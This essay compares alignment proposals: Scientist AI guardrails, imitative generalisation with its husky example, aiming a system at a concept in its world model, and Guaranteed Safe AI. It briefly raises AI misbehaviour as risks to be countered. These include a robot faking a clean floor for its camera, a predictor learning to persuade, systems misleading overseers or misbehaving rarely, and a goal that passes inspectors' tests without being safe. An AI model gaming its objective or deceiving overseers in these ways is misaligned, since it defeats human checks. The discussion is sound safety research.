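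Some people doubt that a powerful predictor would remain free of goals. In the discussion of *a caveat to the orthogonality thesis*, an online post about which goals an AI can have, one commenter argues that a model able to predict people must contain something like their general ability to solve problems. Training might then lead the predictor to use that ability for its own tasks. Another commenter replies that being possible in principle does not make this likely. In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, the alignment researcher Ruthenis raises the related concern that a predictor has to put its findings into words, and learning to explain a prediction to people may be close to learning to persuade them of it. Bengio and colleagues designed their safeguards to address such concerns, but their proposal is a research plan, and only experiments on capable predictors could show whether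 the safeguards are enough.

Even if the predictor is accurate and has no goals, people still have to tell it what to estimate the probability of. Bengio and colleagues themselves write that it seems impossible to state formally how right conduct differs from wrong without listing every case, and compare this with the difficulty of writing laws without loopholes. They are discussing agents' goals, but the problem applies equally to a guardrail that has to estimate the probability of "harm".

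In an invented case, the hospital's agent proposes to tell a woman's daughter about her mother's diagnosis. The predictor is unsure what the hospital means by harm, so it gives each meaning a weight:

| Meaning of "harm" | Weight | Probability that the message causes it | Weight × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical injury | 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.0006 |
| Injury or distress | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Injury, distress or acting against the mother's wishes | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

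The total is about 0.15, so a guardrail with a limit of 0.05 blocks the message. With weights of 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02, the total would be about 0.035 and the guardrail would let the message through. The predictions about the mother and daughter are the same in both cases.

An accurate model of people can show how they use the word "harm", including how often they use it in each sense, but it doesn't settle which kinds of harm the hospital should protect its patients from. The hospital could block any action that is too risky under at least one meaning, but people object to so many things that the guardrail might then block most of what the agent proposes.

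### Giving people better notes

Christiano proposed *imitative generalisation* as a way to avoid training a human simulator. In his scheme, people still answer the questions, but machine learning helps them to be better informed. Barnes (2021) explains a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, using photographs of dogs as an example.

The labellers in this example do not know the breeds, but they have a set of photographs that someone has already labelled. All the huskies in it are standing on snow. In a new, unlabelled set, some huskies are on grass. A neural network trained on the first set might learn that a photograph with a white lower half shows a husky. The scheme tries to prevent this as follows:

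1. A program searches for a text, *z*, that explains how to recognise each breed. It looks for a text that people find plausible and that leads them to the right labels for the old photographs.
2. People cannot judge millions of candidate texts, so one model learns to predict how plausible they would find a text, and another learns to predict how they would label a photograph if they followed it.
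3. People receive the best text, *z*\*, and use it to label a sample of the new photographs.
4. A final model learns to imitate those labels and does the rest of the new set.

The search chooses the text with the highest value of

log *H*(*z*) + Σ log *H*(*y* | *x*, *z*).

*H*(*z*) is the probability people give to the text before seeing any labels. *H*(*y* | *x*, *z*) is the probability they give to the correct label *y* for photograph *x* when they follow the text. The sum covers all the old photographs.

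To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose people think the chance that "a husky is a large, fluffy dog like a wolf" is the right description is 1 in 1,000, and the chance for "a husky is any dog above a white background" is 1 in 1,000,000. Some other breeds look like huskies, so people who follow the first description give the correct label a probability of 0.99, while people who follow the second give it 0.999.

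| Text | log *H*(*z*) | Total with 100 photographs | Total with 1,000 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluffy dog like a wolf | −6.9 | −7.9 | −17.0 |
| White background | −13.8 | −13.9 | −14.8 |

With 100 photographs, the search picks the description of the dog because people find the snow rule implausible, but with 1,000, the snow rule's slightly better fit outweighs its implausibility. The scheme therefore needs either people who are very confident that implausible explanations are wrong, or old photographs that include a few huskies on grass.

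When the search finds the sensible text, the scheme avoids the human simulator even though the final model imitates people, because those people have the benefit of everything useful in the old data. The model also does not have to generalise from easy questions to hard ones, because people have used *z*\* to label a sample of the hard ones.

In the discussion under Barnes's post, Richard Ngo asks how imitative generalisation differs from training a system to predict well and penalising explanations that sound suspicious. Barnes answers that such an explanation need not be the reasoning the system used. In imitative generalisation, people make the predictions using the text, so it has to be useful. Ngo also points out that people are bad at judging in advance how likely a claim is, which is the main reason they need science. Barnes agrees that their judgement is imperfect, but says that the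 judgement of people with AI assistance is the best available.

The main unsolved problem is what *z* should be. A text that contained everything a vision network has learned about images would be extremely long, and searching through long texts is hard. Some knowledge may be impossible to put into words. People can at least look at a drawing of a husky, but it is much less clear what would help them follow instructions about how proteins fold.

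*z* could instead be a neural network with notes on what its parts do, such as "this neuron detects dogs' ears". People could then use the ear detector without knowing how it works. But someone has to make sure the notes are true. A snow detector labelled "husky" would do just as well on the old photographs. People might notice that it responds without any signal from the parts that detect ears, tails and fur, and reject the label as implausible.

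*Notes on Learning the Prior*, an essay on the scheme, reports that Christiano imagined *z* as something like a library, which another model would summarise for people. He later concluded that *z* would have to resemble the structure of the network whose knowledge people want, so the scheme would depend on people being able to understand neural networks. There is a little evidence that people can learn from networks. According to Barnes, a team at OpenAI learned a good deal about telling dog breeds apart by studying pictures of what a network's neurons respond to. But she calls imitative generalisation a research proposal, not yet an algorithm, and later said in an interview that no version she knew of seemed likely to work.

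Even a working version of this proposal would not give a system a goal. It would tell overseers what a plan would lead to, but they would still have to decide whether to approve the plan. Ngo asks whether it matters for the proposal if a system gives bad answers because it is confused or because it is pursuing its own goal. Barnes replies that if people can check a random sample of the kinds of answers they rely on, they no longer have to fear that every answer they can't check is misleading. They would still have to worry about a system that behaves badly only rarely.

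### Aiming a system at a concept it has learned

Ruthenis's essay starts from an imaginary set of tools that let people read and edit an advanced AI's world model, and nothing else in it. With these tools, people could find the variable for a clean floor in a cleaning robot's model, although they could not see the robot's plans or motives. This would solve the pointers problem. The essay then describes several ways to get a system that pursues the chosen variable:

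- **Retrain the AI** to aim at the variable more precisely, in place of whatever it pursues now.
- **Keep only the world model** and train a new policy whose reward comes from the variable. The new policy would not inherit any goals that the old AI had acquired.
- **Write a planner by hand** that searches the world model for actions that lead to a high value of the variable.

Wentworth has a related idea, *retargeting the search*, in which people find the part of a trained AI that searches for plans and give it a new target. Ruthenis thinks reading the world model would make this easier, since people might then have to find only the target.

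If any of these methods worked, an accurate world model would protect against cheating. A planner that aims at the floor variable can predict that holding a photograph up to the camera would leave the floor dirty, so it gives that plan a low value. With a more accurate model, it will recognise more plans that change the camera image without cleaning the floor.

Ruthenis expects a world model to be easier to read than an AI's motives. Many parts of an AI have to use the world model, so its contents should follow a consistent format, and someone who worked out the format could read all of it. Ruthenis acknowledges that the evidence from existing language models is mixed. In one experiment, researchers changed a model's stored location for the Eiffel Tower to Rome. The model then wrote about the tower as though it stood in Rome, but did not mention the tower when it wrote about Rome. If the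 model kept all its facts about Rome in one place, the edit should also have changed what it wrote about Rome. Ruthenis suspects that researchers have not yet found the unified world model inside these systems, or that AI systems only develop one when they become more capable.

Researchers could reliably redirect the maze-solving mouse only within part of its maze, and designers of advanced AI would need targets that are much harder to find in a world model than a place in a maze or a clean floor. Ruthenis considers several, including human values, the process by which people work out their values, and what someone giving an instruction means by it. Readers objected that they expected a world model to contain a concept of chairs, but not of anything as abstract as human values. One pointed out that a model may contain several variables that roughly match a human concept, and that its training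 affects which ones it has. Ruthenis accepts that "human values" may be too muddled to find but expects the other targets to be more definite.

Doing what someone means may not require a very advanced model. A commenter on *a caveat to the orthogonality thesis* observes that a well-trained dog wants to do what its owner wants, although it doesn't always understand, and will obey even when it knows that doing so means less food. The commenter is unsure whether such a goal would last in a system more intelligent than people.

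### Specifying a goal in principle and in practice

The post argues that a system can aim only at things that appear in its observations or its world model. A thermostat cannot try to make as many paperclips as possible, because it has no representation of paperclips. As a system's world model improves, it can pursue more goals, including better ones.

One commenter goes further and argues that a better world model should help a good goal carry over to new situations, because the AI's abilities carry over through that model and the goal has to refer to things in it. Another commenter replies that this conflates what is possible in principle with what people can do in practice. A better model makes it possible to specify a goal closer to what people value, but people may still be unable to understand the model well enough to direct the AI at that goal, or to do so before the AI becomes dangerous.

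The first commenter replies that developers can use each improvement in the model to improve the goal as well, and that they will have to do this anyway to avoid an ontological crisis. But the commenter accepts that the practical claim holds only if there is already a procedure for finding the right concepts in the model, and regards finding such a procedure as the core problem of alignment.

That concession seems right. If a model has a thousand times as many categories, picking one out takes only about 10 more yes-or-no answers in principle. But somebody has to know the answers, and a richer model may contain more categories that nearly match the intended one. Besides "safe", it might have a category for what an inspector would pass as safe and another for what the public would believe was safe.

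Progress in language models supports the optimist in one way, because people can now refer to many concepts with an ordinary word, which nobody could do with the maze-solving mouse. The models in Ashkinaze and colleagues' study could usually apply a value once the researchers had named it. But getting a model to use a concept when it answers a question is easier than making that concept its goal.

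### What each proposal needs from people

All four proposals use human judgement to settle the objective, but they need it in different forms:

| Proposal | What people have to supply | How it could fail with an accurate world model |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed Safe AI | A specification in the model's variables | The specification leaves out a kind of harm |
| Scientist AI | Labels or definitions that show what counts as harm, and a limit on risk | It estimates the wrong kind of harm |
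| Imitative generalisation | Labels, judgements of plausibility, and a form of *z* that people can read | People cannot understand or use what the model knows |
| Aiming at a learned concept | Interpretability tools and a choice of concept | People pick a variable that only resembles the one they want |

The proposals can still help despite these limits. Minimax-regret training also needs people to supply a correct reward, but it removed proxy goals that ordinary training left in place. A warehouse is safer if it can state a few narrow rules and prove that its forklift obeys them, and such rules are currently the most practical of these options.

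The proposals could also make up for one another's weaknesses. Interpretability tools might find a variable for injury in the forklift's world model that covers fumes as well as collisions, and a specification could then refer to that variable. Where no proof is possible, a Scientist AI could estimate the risk.

The proposals differ in how easily people could discover their own mistakes. Anyone who reads the forklift's specification can see that it omits fumes, and a text about huskies that describes only snow immediately looks odd. A badly chosen variable is harder to notice. If the warehouse made "what an inspector would pass as safe" the forklift's goal, the forklift would behave well in every test that an inspector could judge.
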